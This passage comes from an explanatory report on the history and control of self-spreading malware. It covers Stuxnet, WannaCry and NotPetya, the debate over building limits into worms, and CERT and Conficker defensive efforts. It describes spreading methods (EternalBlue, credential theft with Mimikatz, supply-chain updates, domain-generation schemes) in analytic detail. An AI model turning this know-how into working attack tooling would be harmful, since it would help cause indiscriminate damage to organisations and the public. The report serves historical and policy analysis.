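Unlike Morris, Stuxnet's makers also had a way to recall some copies of their worm. Stuxnet could uninstall itself, and an update sent to one connected machine could pass to others on the same local network. In principle the makers could have ordered many copies to delete themselves, though not those on isolated machines. Symantec saw no sign that the attackers sent any further programs. Once defenders had redirected the two web addresses to keep the attackers out, the makers could no longer recall copies that way. Obama let the operation continue, and according to Sanger another version of the worm hit the centrifuges within a week.

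### What others could learn from it

The worm's spread also exposed its design. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported it on 17 June 2010. By mid-October Microsoft had patched most of the flaws it used, and analysts in several countries had analysed its code. Farwell and Rohozinski thought its quick neutralisation cast doubt on how effective such attacks could be.

Besides the attack on rotor speeds, the analysts found an older payload that the makers had left in the program, switched off. It was designed to close valves and raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while showing control-room operators a 21-second loop of normal readings. Langner considers it about ten times as complex as the attack that replaced it. A sample of the early version had been in a public malware collection since 2007, but nobody had understood it. He thinks it might have stayed unnoticed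 if the later version had not spread.

Langner argues that although Stuxnet's target was unique, its techniques were general, and an attacker would not need a government's resources to reuse them. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes Langner's description of the worm as "a useful blueprint to future attackers". The concern persisted, and in July 2025 the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing, *Fully Operational* (2025), on Stuxnet and later threats to critical infrastructure.

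Farwell and Rohozinski called Stuxnet a patchwork of techniques that criminals already used. The record partly supports them on how the worm spread. Another malicious program had exploited the same flaw in viewing USB drives in 2008, and a security magazine had published the flaw Stuxnet used in the Windows printing service in April 2009. But Symantec described the payload's method of hiding code on a controller as the first of its kind. The payload was also the part most valuable to an imitator.

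Duqu, the closest known relative of Stuxnet, is poor evidence that others imitated the worm. Researchers in Budapest alerted Symantec to Duqu, an espionage program, in October 2011. In *W32.Duqu*, Chien, OMurchu and Falliere judged it nearly identical to Stuxnet and concluded that its creators either had written Stuxnet or had access to its source code, the program as its programmers wrote it. Someone who had captured the worm would have had only the compiled version, which is much harder to modify.

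Obama repeatedly warned aides that if the United States admitted to using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers could cite the admission to justify their own attacks.

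## Losing control of the damage: NotPetya, 2017

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic spying service. This gave attackers elsewhere American code, which was more useful to them than an American precedent. Within eleven weeks two other governments had used the tools in worms that they then lost control of, North Korea in WannaCry and Russia in NotPetya.

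### The stolen exploits

The most powerful of the tools was EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in an old Windows file-sharing system. It required no action by the computer's user and gave the attacker the highest level of access. According to Halstead and Righetti, NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit, and the agency then used it to spy for at least five years. About 400 million computers were vulnerable to it until Microsoft fixed the flaw.

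Although an exploit doesn't copy itself, anyone who has the file can copy it, so the NSA could not recall EternalBlue. It could only get the flaw fixed. It warned Microsoft early in 2017, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. As with Code Red, many owners were slow to install the patch.

Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment. They count only two major worm attacks since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, and both came within weeks of the leak. Either the two governments could not make such exploits themselves, or they preferred to save their own for spying. The argument is stronger for WannaCry than for NotPetya. Russia's hackers may have had the stolen tools by February 2017, before the public did, and the security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), says they began work on the worm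 in December 2016. They would probably have attacked Ukraine that year even without the leak, though perhaps less effectively.

A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within a few weeks, after the press noticed it.

### WannaCry and its kill switch

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May. Each copy searched its local network and random internet addresses for machines vulnerable to EternalBlue, infected them, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. The worm infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours.

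Before encrypting anything, each copy of the worm tried to contact a gibberish web address, and it stopped if it got a response. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it for a small fee. After that, most new copies did not encrypt their victims' files. The worm could still do damage where a firewall kept it from reaching the address. Some internet providers may have made things worse by blocking the address, presumably because they thought it was part of the attack.

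Nobody outside North Korea knows why the kill switch was there. Based on flaws in the code, Hutchins thinks the worm got out before its makers meant to release it. Halstead and Righetti mention another possibility, that the makers wanted some control over the spread. If so, they chose a control that anyone could use, and an outsider used it before they did.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost around $1 billion, based on scaling up the losses of England's National Health Service. They get an upper limit of about $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as one of NotPetya's. The attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom.

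### How NotPetya got into Ukraine, and out again

NotPetya was the work of Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Sandworm had already cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine twice, and engineers restored it within hours each time. With NotPetya, the group attacked the country's businesses through their tax software.

About 80% of Ukrainian firms used an accounting program called M.E.Doc. Its small developer sent out updates from a server whose software, Maschmeyer reports, had last been updated in February 2013. Sandworm took over the server and on 22 June hid NotPetya in a routine update, which customers' computers installed automatically. Sandworm activated the malware five days later.

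The worm could spread from the first computer in an organisation to the others in two ways. It broke into unpatched machines with EternalBlue and a related NSA exploit, and it logged in to patched machines with stolen passwords. It read the passwords out of a computer's memory with Mimikatz, a tool that a French researcher created in 2011, according to Columbia SIPA (2022). If an administrator had logged in to one infected machine, NotPetya could take the administrator's password and log in to hundreds of others with it, so a company that had patched nearly all its computers could still lose them all.

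NotPetya spread only within the networks of organisations it had already entered, whereas WannaCry tried random addresses across the internet. This limit would have kept NotPetya in Ukraine if those networks had ended at the border, but many multinational companies had their Ukrainian offices on the same network as all their others. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and through that computer the worm reached Maersk offices around the world. The limit worked as written, but it confined the worm to company networks rather than to Ukraine.

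### Why paying could not restore the files

ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* describes how infected computers displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. The demand was almost certainly a disguise. Sandworm had adapted the worm from Petya, a 2016 criminal program that encrypted the master file table, the index Windows uses to find files on a disk. NotPetya encrypted both the table and the files themselves.

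A ransomware operator who wants to sell files back to a victim has to keep the key that unlocks them and know which victim it belongs to. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study of the attack's economic effects, reports that NotPetya was not designed to keep track of its keys. Once NotPetya had encrypted a disk, neither the owner nor Sandworm could decrypt it, so the only remedy was a backup that the worm had not reached.

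Maersk had many copies of the database that recorded its network's users and their permissions, and the worm destroyed all but one. That copy, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected the computer holding it shortly before the attack. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg on how Maersk retrieved it. The connection from Ghana was so slow that sending the data to the recovery team in England would have taken days, and nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa. One employee carried the hard drive to an airport in Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to London.

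### Who was hit

Maschmeyer's figure of 500,000 disabled computers in Ukraine comes from one anonymous security expert, who extrapolated from the companies he had helped. Since about three quarters of infections were in Ukraine, Halstead and Righetti infer some 670,000 worldwide. A Ukrainian official claimed that a tenth of all computers in the country failed that day and that half of those were beyond repair. None of these numbers is a proper count. More reliable reports from individual organisations indicate that the worm infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and 70% of those at the post office.

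NotPetya reached organisations in about 65 countries outside Ukraine. Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and about 4,500 newspaper articles for large listed firms that the malware had directly harmed, and found eight with usable data.

| Company | Reported loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Manufacturing, research and sales interrupted; some vaccine orders unfilled |
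| FedEx (delivery) | $400 million | European subsidiary TNT Express still partly working by hand six weeks later |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs reinstalled in ten days |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | Deliveries disrupted worldwide |
| Reckitt Benckiser (household goods) | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
| Nuance (dictation software) | $92 million | Transcription service for hospitals disrupted |
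| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Sites cut off from email for days; sales delayed |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Limited damage, because its systems were not fully connected to each other |

WPP's small loss supports the explanation of how the worm travelled. The company was large and had many offices, but it had never connected all its systems.

The worm also hit many companies in Russia, including the state-owned oil company Rosneft. Halstead and Righetti judge the damage there to be significant, but there is no good estimate of it.

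### What it cost

The usual figure for NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. It comes from Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, and nobody has published a calculation behind it.

Crosignani and colleagues offer the only detailed academic estimate. The eight companies' own losses add up to $1.8 billion. To find out what the attack cost the companies that dealt with them, the study compared 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that had no such link. It measured each firm's profit as a share of its assets and calculated

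effect = (change at linked firms) − (change at similar unlinked firms).

Suppose profits at the victims' customers fell from 6% of assets to 4.5%, while profits at similar firms fell from 6% to 5.8%. The estimated effect of the attack would be a drop of 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 percentage points. Subtracting the similar firms' drop removes the effect of whatever else happened in the industry that year.

The study found an effect of 1.3 points for customers, about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. That implies a loss of $7.3 billion, four times what the victims lost. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The study found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers, perhaps because they could still deliver or could sell to somebody else. The estimate for customers has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the 95% range runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 points, and the loss in dollars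 could be far smaller than $7.3 billion or nearly double.

Adding the two parts gives $9.1 billion, close to Bossert's figure. The match is only limited support for that figure, because the study leaves out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine, where most of the infections were. Halstead and Righetti calculate that including these victims would raise the total to about $17 billion. They also point out that the study's total could be too high, because when a customer of Maersk loses a sale, a competitor may gain it, and society then loses less than the customer does. If the competitor is in the comparison group, its gain also inflates the measured effect.

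Their second method starts from Ukraine's losses and gives a much lower figure. The country's finance minister said the attack cost 0.5% of GDP, or about $560 million. Dividing that by 500,000 infections gives roughly $1,100 each. Scaling this up for richer countries, in proportion to income per person, gives $2.6 billion worldwide. Both inputs are weak, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations". Halstead and Righetti put more weight on the study of company accounts and settle on about $10 billion. That is a reasonable rough estimate, but the evidence is also consistent with a total of $4 billion or $15 billion.

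Measuring the damage in dollars also understates Ukraine's share of the suffering. Income per person in Ukraine was a tenth or less of that in many of the other affected countries, so the same hardship there amounts to a much smaller sum.

Halstead and Righetti go on to ask how bad a worst case could have been in 2017. NotPetya already carried EternalBlue, and only a small change would have let it spread between networks as WannaCry did. They try several calculations:

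- If the whole world had lost 0.5% of its GDP, as Ukraine reportedly did, the cost would have been $408 billion.
- If the worm had ruined 5% of the world's two billion computers, replacing them at $500 each would have cost $50 billion. (Halstead and Righetti print $25 billion, apparently a slip in the arithmetic.)
- The insurer Lloyd's, imagining a global ransomware attack that spread by email, arrived at between $85 billion and $193 billion.

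They also extend WannaCry's growth for another 13 hours and get nearly $4 trillion in damage, which they reject as too high. A worm's growth slows as it runs out of uninfected computers, and defenders would have begun disconnecting machines. Damage also does not rise in proportion to infections, since a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. Their final figure, on the order of $100 billion, is a judgement that relies on the Lloyd's scenarios. It applies to the computers of 2017, and Windows has since become harder to attack.

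### Did the makers care where it went?

The attack was meant to destroy data in Ukraine, so the damage there was not a loss of control. It is unclear whether the other quarter of the infections, which were outside Ukraine, were. Either Sandworm meant to confine the worm to Ukraine and failed, or it did not much care who else was harmed.

Two features of the attack suggest that it was meant for Ukraine. Sandworm released the worm through a program used almost only for doing business there, and the worm did not search the wider internet for targets, although it carried an exploit well suited to that. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. But the makers may have left out the wider search to avoid detection, since random searching creates a lot of traffic and might have alerted defenders sooner.

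The Russian victims are harder to explain, because Russian military intelligence had no obvious reason to attack its own state's oil company. Halstead and Righetti class the harm to Russian firms as unforeseen, but it was at least foreseeable. In May Sandworm had sent another program, XData, through the same M.E.Doc server, and it infected 134 victims. In an early tally, about nine in ten of them were in Ukraine and a few were in Russia. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian security expert, speculates that XData was a trial run for mapping the victims' networks. If he is right, Sandworm had some warning that malware sent through M.E.Doc could reach victims outside Ukraine.

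Maschmeyer argues that the scale of the attack was an accident. He thinks it very unlikely that Sandworm could have predicted in a few weeks how the worm would spread through hundreds of thousands of machines. He quotes a forensic analyst, Anton Cherepanov, who concluded that the attackers had "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities" and that it "went out of control". This account suits Maschmeyer's own theory that covert attacks must give up control to gain speed and force. But Cherepanov reached his conclusion from the technical evidence, days after the attack and four years before Maschmeyer published.

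Maschmeyer reports a rival reading, in which the foreign companies were also targets and the attack was a warning against doing business in Ukraine. Any company that paid taxes there was likely to have M.E.Doc, so the choice of software fits this explanation as well as the other. This reading might also account for some Russian victims, if they had Ukrainian offices. Maschmeyer considers it plausible but finds little tangible evidence for it. The fake ransom demand would also have obscured any warning Russia intended.

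Sandworm's next attack, BadRabbit, came in October 2017 and reused much of NotPetya's code. This time the encryption was reversible, and people had to click on a fake software update to infect themselves. It reached only about 200 targets. Sandworm seems to have been correcting a mistake, which is how Maschmeyer reads it. But preparations for BadRabbit seem to have begun around September 2016, well before NotPetya, so some of the restraint may have been planned from the start. Also, 65% of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is odd if the group wanted to spare Russian companies.

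Sandworm was most likely reckless about some of the victims and lost control of the rest. Anyone who spreads malware through a country's tax software must expect to hit the foreign companies that pay tax there, and Sandworm evidently accepted that. It is much less likely that Sandworm expected an infection on one computer in Ukraine to shut down Maersk's offices on several continents, or that it wanted to hit Rosneft. The attack later led to sanctions on Russia and criminal charges against GRU officers.

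In terms of the four questions, control failed first over reach, as it had with Stuxnet. The consequences were far worse because of the payload. Stuxnet's did nothing at Chevron, while NotPetya's wrecked the computers it reached by mistake, destroying data in Copenhagen just as it did in Kyiv. Nobody could undo the damage, because even the GRU had no keys to give the Russian companies it had hit.

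## Whether limits can be built into a self-spreading program

Stuxnet and NotPetya both had limits on their spread, but both reached many computers that their makers probably did not mean to infect. Bellovin, Landau and Lin (2017) still argue that cyberweapons do not have to be indiscriminate, and Stuxnet is one of their main examples. Their critics doubt that attackers can know enough about a target or have enough time for careful design.

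### What a precise weapon requires

Under Bellovin, Landau and Lin's conditions, the attacker must be able to direct the weapon at a chosen target, and using it there must do as little significant harm as possible to anyone else.

To meet the first condition, the attacker has to describe the target so exactly that the description fits nothing else. An internet address may be enough to get the program to the right network. The program then has to compare the machines it finds with the description, for example by the model and layout of the equipment, and do no damage if they differ. The spreading must not cause serious disruption either. In their view, the Morris worm would fail that test and Stuxnet would easily pass it.

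The second condition is harder to meet, because computers depend on one another in ways that outsiders can't easily see. A foreign ministry's mail server may also carry the health ministry's mail. Damaging a machine can do more harm to other systems than destroying it, because they may be programmed to cope with a lost connection but may not detect late or corrupted data. An attacker can watch for side effects, but only on known connections.

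All this usually takes much more intelligence than a conventional strike. *Cyber Ricochet*, Leitzel's 2012 paper for the US Army War College, quotes US Cyber Command's director of intelligence as saying that precision takes "enormous amounts of intelligence, planning, great care". Leitzel compares malware to bullets that ricochet. He advises leaders to ask, before approving an operation, what could control unintended spread and whether friendly computers have the same flaw as the target.

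Bellovin, Landau and Lin's examples are better evidence about cyberattacks in general than about worms. They are mainly the attacks on Estonia, Georgia, Iran and Sony. In Estonia and Georgia, the attackers flooded websites and servers with traffic, a method that does not spread from machine to machine. At Sony, people spent months choosing the systems by hand, although a worm then wiped the disks. Bellovin, Landau and Lin also mention Shamoon, which erased disks at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 and stayed inside the company because it spread only through shared network drives. NotPetya had a similar limit, but that limit failed when company networks crossed borders.

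That leaves Stuxnet as the main evidence on worms. It shows that makers who know a target very well can limit what a worm does, but it doesn't show that they can limit where it spreads. Whether this is enough depends on how much it matters when a worm infects computers without damaging them. *The Principle of Distinction*, a 2023 legal briefing from the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that software can be precise, but its examples of indiscriminate attacks include malware that copies itself, uses a flaw found in both civilian and military systems, and is released into an open network. The ban on indiscriminate attacks applies only in armed conflict, and states disagree about whether disabling computers without physically damaging them counts as an attack.

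### Aitel's objections

In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, the cybersecurity practitioner Aitel (2016) criticised a draft of the article. He accepted that software can select its targets more precisely than ordinary weapons can. He mainly objected that the article's definition of a cyberweapon covered programs for spying as well as programs for destruction, which he argued made its policy advice incoherent.

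He also thought the draft made targets sound too definite. An operation might be aimed at everyone who visits a certain website, and nobody knows in advance who or how many they will be. Internet addresses don't reliably identify targets either, because several users can share one and providers reassign them.

Bellovin, Landau and Lin were aware of some of these difficulties. They discussed whether countries could publish the addresses of hospitals and other protected sites, or put a machine-readable mark on their computers, so that weapons could avoid them. But an army could mark its own computers as a hospital's, searching for the mark might reveal the program, and published addresses would go out of date. Aitel suggested investing instead in better defences for the systems that countries want to protect.

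Aitel's doubts about reuse have held up less well. Bellovin, Landau and Lin warned that others could copy a weapon once it had been used. Aitel replied that nobody could point to repurposed code causing real trouble, and he gave leaked hacking tools as an example. Within a year, North Korea and Russia had both put stolen NSA exploits, including EternalBlue, into worms. He also asked why anyone should worry about copying if a precise weapon requires so much knowledge of one target. EternalBlue suggests that the danger lies in the exploit, which works on any computer with the flaw it targets, even though a payload may fit only one plant.

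### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues that precision has a price. His "subversive trilemma" concerns three things an attacker wants:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- Intensity combines how severely the attack hits each target with how many targets it hits.
- Control covers both the systems the attacker has broken into and the effects produced through them.

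The trade-offs arise because hackers work secretly through systems that somebody else designed and owns. They have to find a flaw, get in, learn how the system works and stay hidden until they act. If they hurry, they learn less and make more mistakes, so they have less control. Reaching more machines, or more sensitive ones, raises the risk of discovery, and reducing that risk takes time. Better control requires more preparation and usually fewer targets. Maschmeyer concludes that an attacker can maximise at most two of the three. He tested this on five operations against Ukraine, four of them by Sandworm.

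| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers disrupted days before the vote | Staff restored them from backups within 20 hours |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost electricity | Staff restored power by hand within 6 hours |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of the city lost power at night | The attackers made an addressing error; power returned in 75 minutes |
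| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Data destroyed for good; spread to some 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | Temporary disruption, no significant collateral damage |

The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Maschmeyer counts an operation as poorly controlled if victims discover it early, if it fails, if they repair the damage quickly, or if it harms bystanders. The first three operations were poorly controlled by that measure, but only NotPetya escaped its makers.

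The preparation times are also questionable. The 31 months given for the second attack on the power grid seem to be counted from May 2014, when preparations for the first attack began. If they are counted from the first blackout instead, the second attack took only 12 months, which would make the more ambitious attack the quicker one to prepare. Maschmeyer acknowledges that none of the five cases tested his prediction that greater speed alone reduces intensity and control.

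The worm BadRabbit took twice as long to prepare as NotPetya and stayed small, as the trilemma predicts. But two attacks by the same group can't establish a general rule. Stuxnet fits only partly, because about five years of development gave its makers control over its effects but not over how far it spread.

### Healey's objections and Maschmeyer's reply

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, accepted that there are real trade-offs between speed, intensity and control but thought Maschmeyer had misjudged where they apply. American bomber commanders in the Second World War faced them too, so they are not unique to secret operations. Healey wanted to add secrecy as a fourth variable, since some attackers work hard to stay hidden and others barely try.

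Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that bombs differ from hacking. An air force owns its bombs, can calculate their power in advance and can still use them after the enemy detects the attack. Hackers depend on the victim's machines and lose their access if the victim finds and removes them. He treats secrecy as a precondition of hacking operations rather than something to trade against speed, intensity and control.

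This reply is convincing for an intruder who needs continued access, but less so for a worm that has already been released. Discovery did not stop NotPetya, which spread and destroyed data without further help from its makers, Sandworm. That independence made the worm hard for both its victims and Sandworm to stop.

Their most important disagreement is about scale. Healey pointed out that a single operation can reach many victims when their computers share a flaw, and argued that such attacks could be far more useful than the trilemma suggests. Maschmeyer answered that the risk of losing control grows with scale, and that mayhem seldom serves a clear purpose. Healey did not show that an attacker could operate at that scale and still keep control.

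Healey also expected connected devices, AI and a more dangerous political climate to make cyberattacks more effective. In his original article, Maschmeyer had acknowledged that AI might help attackers map networks and direct large operations, but he expected it to also help defenders detect intrusions. Healey doubted that many defenders could afford such tools. Maschmeyer replied that new technology may shift the trade-offs but is unlikely to remove them.

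### How different limits fail

Neither side's argument implies that built-in limits are useless. How well a limit works depends on what it is meant to control and what its maker must assume about other people's computers. The ICRC briefing calls a check of the target "system-fencing" and a restriction to certain internet addresses "geo-fencing", and it uses "kill switch" for both a stop date and a remote command.

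| Limit | What it controls | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the target | Effects | The description fits the target and nothing else | A bystander's machine matches and suffers the damage; if the target has changed, nothing happens |
| Cap on copies | Copying | Limiting each copy or drive also limits the total | Each copy obeys the cap but the total keeps growing, as with Stuxnet; or the check breaks down under load, as with Morris's worm |
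| Stop date | How long the program spreads | Clocks are right, and little harm happens before the date | Machines with slow clocks carry on; a fast worm has finished long before |
| Kill switch | Recall | Copies can receive the signal, and somebody sends it in time | Isolated copies carry on; outsiders may find the switch and use it, as with WannaCry |
| Geographic restriction | Reach | Addresses and networks correspond to places | Addresses change hands; a company network crosses the border, as with NotPetya |

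A program that checks its target does no damage if it finds nothing it recognises, so most gaps in the maker's knowledge leave bystanders unharmed. With a kill switch, by contrast, a copy that gets no signal normally keeps running. A maker could instead have every copy stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue, but these messages would help defenders find the program, and they could not reach an isolated network like the one at Natanz.

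The limits also depend on each other. Suppose that a check of the target wrongly matches one bystander's computer in a million, and that such errors are independent. If the worm reaches n computers, the chance of at least one wrong match is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n.

If a worm's check for its target has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching each computer, the chance of at least one wrong match is about 10% across 100,000 computers and 63% across a million. A check that is good enough for a small outbreak may therefore be inadequate for a large one, and a maker who loses control of the worm's copying or reach can also be less sure of its effects. In practice, the errors would probably not be independent. If the target description fits a common product, the worm could damage every installation of it.

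Kill switches also raise the problem of who should be able to use them. A switch that anyone can operate, like WannaCry's, is better for the public, but it lets victims end the attack, so makers have a reason to keep the switch to themselves or leave it out. Even a private switch works only if somebody notices the trouble in time, which is hardly possible with a worm as fast as Slammer.

### Judging operations by their engineering

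*Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) argues that governments will not give up cyber operations and should agree on standards for conducting them. Under these standards, attackers would test their tools on simulated networks, choose targets carefully, avoid going through devices such as medical equipment to reach a target, and keep criminals out of any back doors they install. Officials would supervise the operators and keep logs of what they do. A worm would have clear boundaries, check its surroundings before acting, and include a kill switch its operator could use at any time.

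Adams and colleagues mainly compare two spying campaigns, neither of which used a worm. Russian hackers hid a back door in software from the company SolarWinds, which gave them access to thousands of organisations, but they disabled most of the back doors without using them. Chinese government hackers put back doors on every vulnerable Microsoft Exchange mail server they could find and protected them with passwords that were easy to guess, so criminals could get in too. Adams and colleagues call the first operation "somewhat responsible" and the second irresponsible. They think Russia and China might accept rules against carelessness more readily than a ban on hacking, because the United States could plausibly follow such rules too.

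They also say that such rules should be verifiable, and to some extent they would be. Anyone who captures a worm can look in its code for a stop date, a cap or a check of the target, as Symantec did with Stuxnet. Investigators can also see where a program went and whether its back doors were open to others, but they can't tell from the code whether the maker tested the program properly, who approved its release or whether anybody was ready to send a stop command. According to Lawfare, the UK's National Cyber Force promised in 2023 that its operations would be accountable, precise and carefully calibrated, but outsiders have little means of checking most of that.

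Finding a limit in the code doesn't show that the limit is adequate. The Morris worm checked for existing copies of itself, and an inspector might have approved the idea without noticing how badly it would work. Encryption makes inspection even harder. Bellovin, Landau and Lin recommend that attackers encrypt the important parts of a weapon so that only the target machine can unlock them, as the makers of the spyware Gauss did. This hinders reuse, but it also stops outsiders from confirming what the weapon would do and to whom.

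DGAP, a German foreign policy think tank, goes further and considers it almost impossible to tell whether an operation was conducted responsibly. An attacker who hits few machines may be acting with restraint or may only be trying to avoid detection. This is a good reason not to praise the attacker, but it does less to undermine the rules, since bystanders benefit either way. DGAP's stronger objection to the rules is that governments have incentives to act less responsibly. They can't learn from simulated networks how a real opponent will react, so they are tempted to test their weapons on real networks, and a worm with less freedom to spread may also be less effective.

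A more recent proposal relies less on the attacker's methods and more on results. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, lists seven "red flags" that should prompt a firm response from the state that was attacked. One is losing operational control, for instance by releasing a worm without a reliable kill switch. Outsiders can often establish that a worm spread indiscriminately. Part of Interface's reasoning is that they have a harder time showing that the damage exceeded what the operation needed, because they would have to know what the attacker was trying to achieve.

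Both kinds of evidence usually become available only after the worm has been released. Interface suggests that a state which discovers an inadequately controlled worm on another state's systems might be justified in disabling those systems before the worm takes full effect. But the first state would have to break into those systems to find the worm, and it could hardly prove its case without revealing how it got in.

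## Stopping and removing a program after it has spread

System administrators, software companies, university researchers and the organisations that run the internet's naming system have done most of the practical work of stopping worms, and governments have done little. These groups have become fairly good at cutting a worm off from its maker and protecting computers it has not yet reached. They have had much less success removing it from infected computers, because those belong to other people, often in other countries, and the groups usually have no authority over them.

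### The first emergency response team

The people who stopped the Morris worm in November 1988 worked by telephone and email with whoever they happened to know. An administrator who received a repair from a stranger could not rule out that it was another malicious program, or that the caller was only pretending to be from MIT. In *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of the response teams that grew out of that week, Slayton and Clarke (2020) conclude that administrators resolved such doubts by relying on people they knew personally.

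According to the Foundation for American Innovation, participants at a review meeting a few days later concluded that somebody needed to be in charge. The Defense Department's research agency made a handshake agreement with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. On 6 December the department announced the first computer emergency response team, CERT/CC, which got its first call that night. By the end of the week its manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time. Some of the early staff had never worked in computer security.

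CERT/CC answered calls day and night, passed reports to people who could analyse them, pressed software makers for fixes and published advice. Like other teams of this kind, it could not order anyone to act, so machine owners were free to ignore its advice.

Pethia's team was meant to be one of many, each serving its own network. A worm called WANK soon showed why the teams would need to talk to each other. It spread in 1989 through DECnet, a network separate from the internet. Researchers at several sites analysed it independently, and small errors in their work kept them from realising they all had the same worm.

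In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams set up a system for sharing information, which became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) two years later. It grew slowly outside the United States. In March 1993, 16 of its 21 member teams were American and the other five were European. By September 1996, 42 of its 59 teams were American. Teams from Japan and Korea joined in 1998, the first South American teams in 2002 and the first African teams in 2010.

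### Why the network grew slowly

When the email worm Melissa spread around the world in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to collect and summarize its members' reports. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who had helped found Germany's academic response team, recalled that "most of the global map was blank".

Slayton and Clarke argue that the main obstacle was trust rather than technology. A team that warns others about an unrepaired flaw also tells them what to attack, so it has to trust them to keep the details secret. By 1998 FIRST required every applicant to supply an encryption key, which let teams keep their messages secret and confirm who had sent them. But having a key didn't prove that a sender was competent or discreet. Response teams also published standards of conduct that year, but a team could endorse the standards without following them.

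Teams therefore relied on people vouching for each other. A new member of FIRST needed a nomination from an existing member. In Europe, Kossakowski and a Dutch colleague, Don Stikvoort, started a service in 2000 that checked teams' practices for a fee, and by 2006 it had accredited 48 of them. An attempt at a central European coordination centre had closed in 1999, after some national teams complained that it was too top-down and competed with their own work. Asian and Pacific teams founded their own network in 2003. A year later Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint exercise, although nationalist hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese sites.

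Slayton and Clarke rely heavily on interviews with 17 early leaders of this field, who spent much of their careers building personal relationships and may overrate how much those relationships mattered. Lack of money, language differences and time zones also held the network back. In 1992, for example, Australia's government refused to fund a national team, but three universities started one with very little money.

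The best support for the argument is an attempt to automate the work. European and American teams spent years designing a common format that would let computers exchange incident reports. It became an internet standard in 2007, but teams found they could use it only with partners they already trusted, after agreeing in detail how to fill it in, so it did not replace the relationships between them.

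Kossakowski and Moira West-Brown of CERT/CC had anticipated this in 1999. They thought it unlikely that any single organisation could win the trust of every nation, and proposed that many teams coordinate instead.

### Conficker and the race for addresses

Conficker was a much larger test of that kind of cooperation. It began spreading on 21 November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. Over 15 hours, the number of infected computers trying to get into one monitoring station rose from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000 an hour. In January 2009 a security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the response.

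The worm's author wanted a way to send it new instructions. Every day, all the infected machines computed the same list of 250 random-looking web addresses and tried to contact them. The author could compute the list too, register one of the addresses and leave instructions there. Shutting down that address would have achieved little, because the next day's list was different.

Researchers worked out how the program generated its lists of addresses, so they could compute the lists in advance. Early in 2009 an informal coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, set out to register or block every address before the author could use it. It included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and several registries, the organisations that control all addresses with a given ending, such as .com or .cn. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the naming system, waived its registration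 fees. China's registry agreed to help sooner than the group had expected. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every address for the next ten days.

The author responded with a new version, Conficker C, which from 1 April would generate 50,000 addresses a day with more than 100 endings. Most of those endings belonged to individual countries, and the group had less than three weeks to persuade their registries to block the addresses. ICANN had never tried to contact all of those registries in an emergency. Some wanted a court order before they would block an address that already had an owner. A few replied that blocking the addresses would break their national law, and one registry accused ICANN of threatening it. The great majority cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked the whole list.

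The defenders had to block every address, because with the early versions a single missed one could give the author access to any infected machine that was online that day. The group missed two in March. In all, the author upgraded nearly a million machines to version C.

A machine with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so a single missed address had a 500/50,000 = 1% chance of reaching it that day. An author who got one address past the defenders every day for a month would have reached

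1 − 0.99^30 = 26%

of the machines. The longer list therefore made blocking far more laborious but made each mistake less costly. Some members suspected that it was a decoy, because version C could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. The author's last known update, in April, used that route. It installed a program for sending spam and another that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software, and it removed itself on 3 May.

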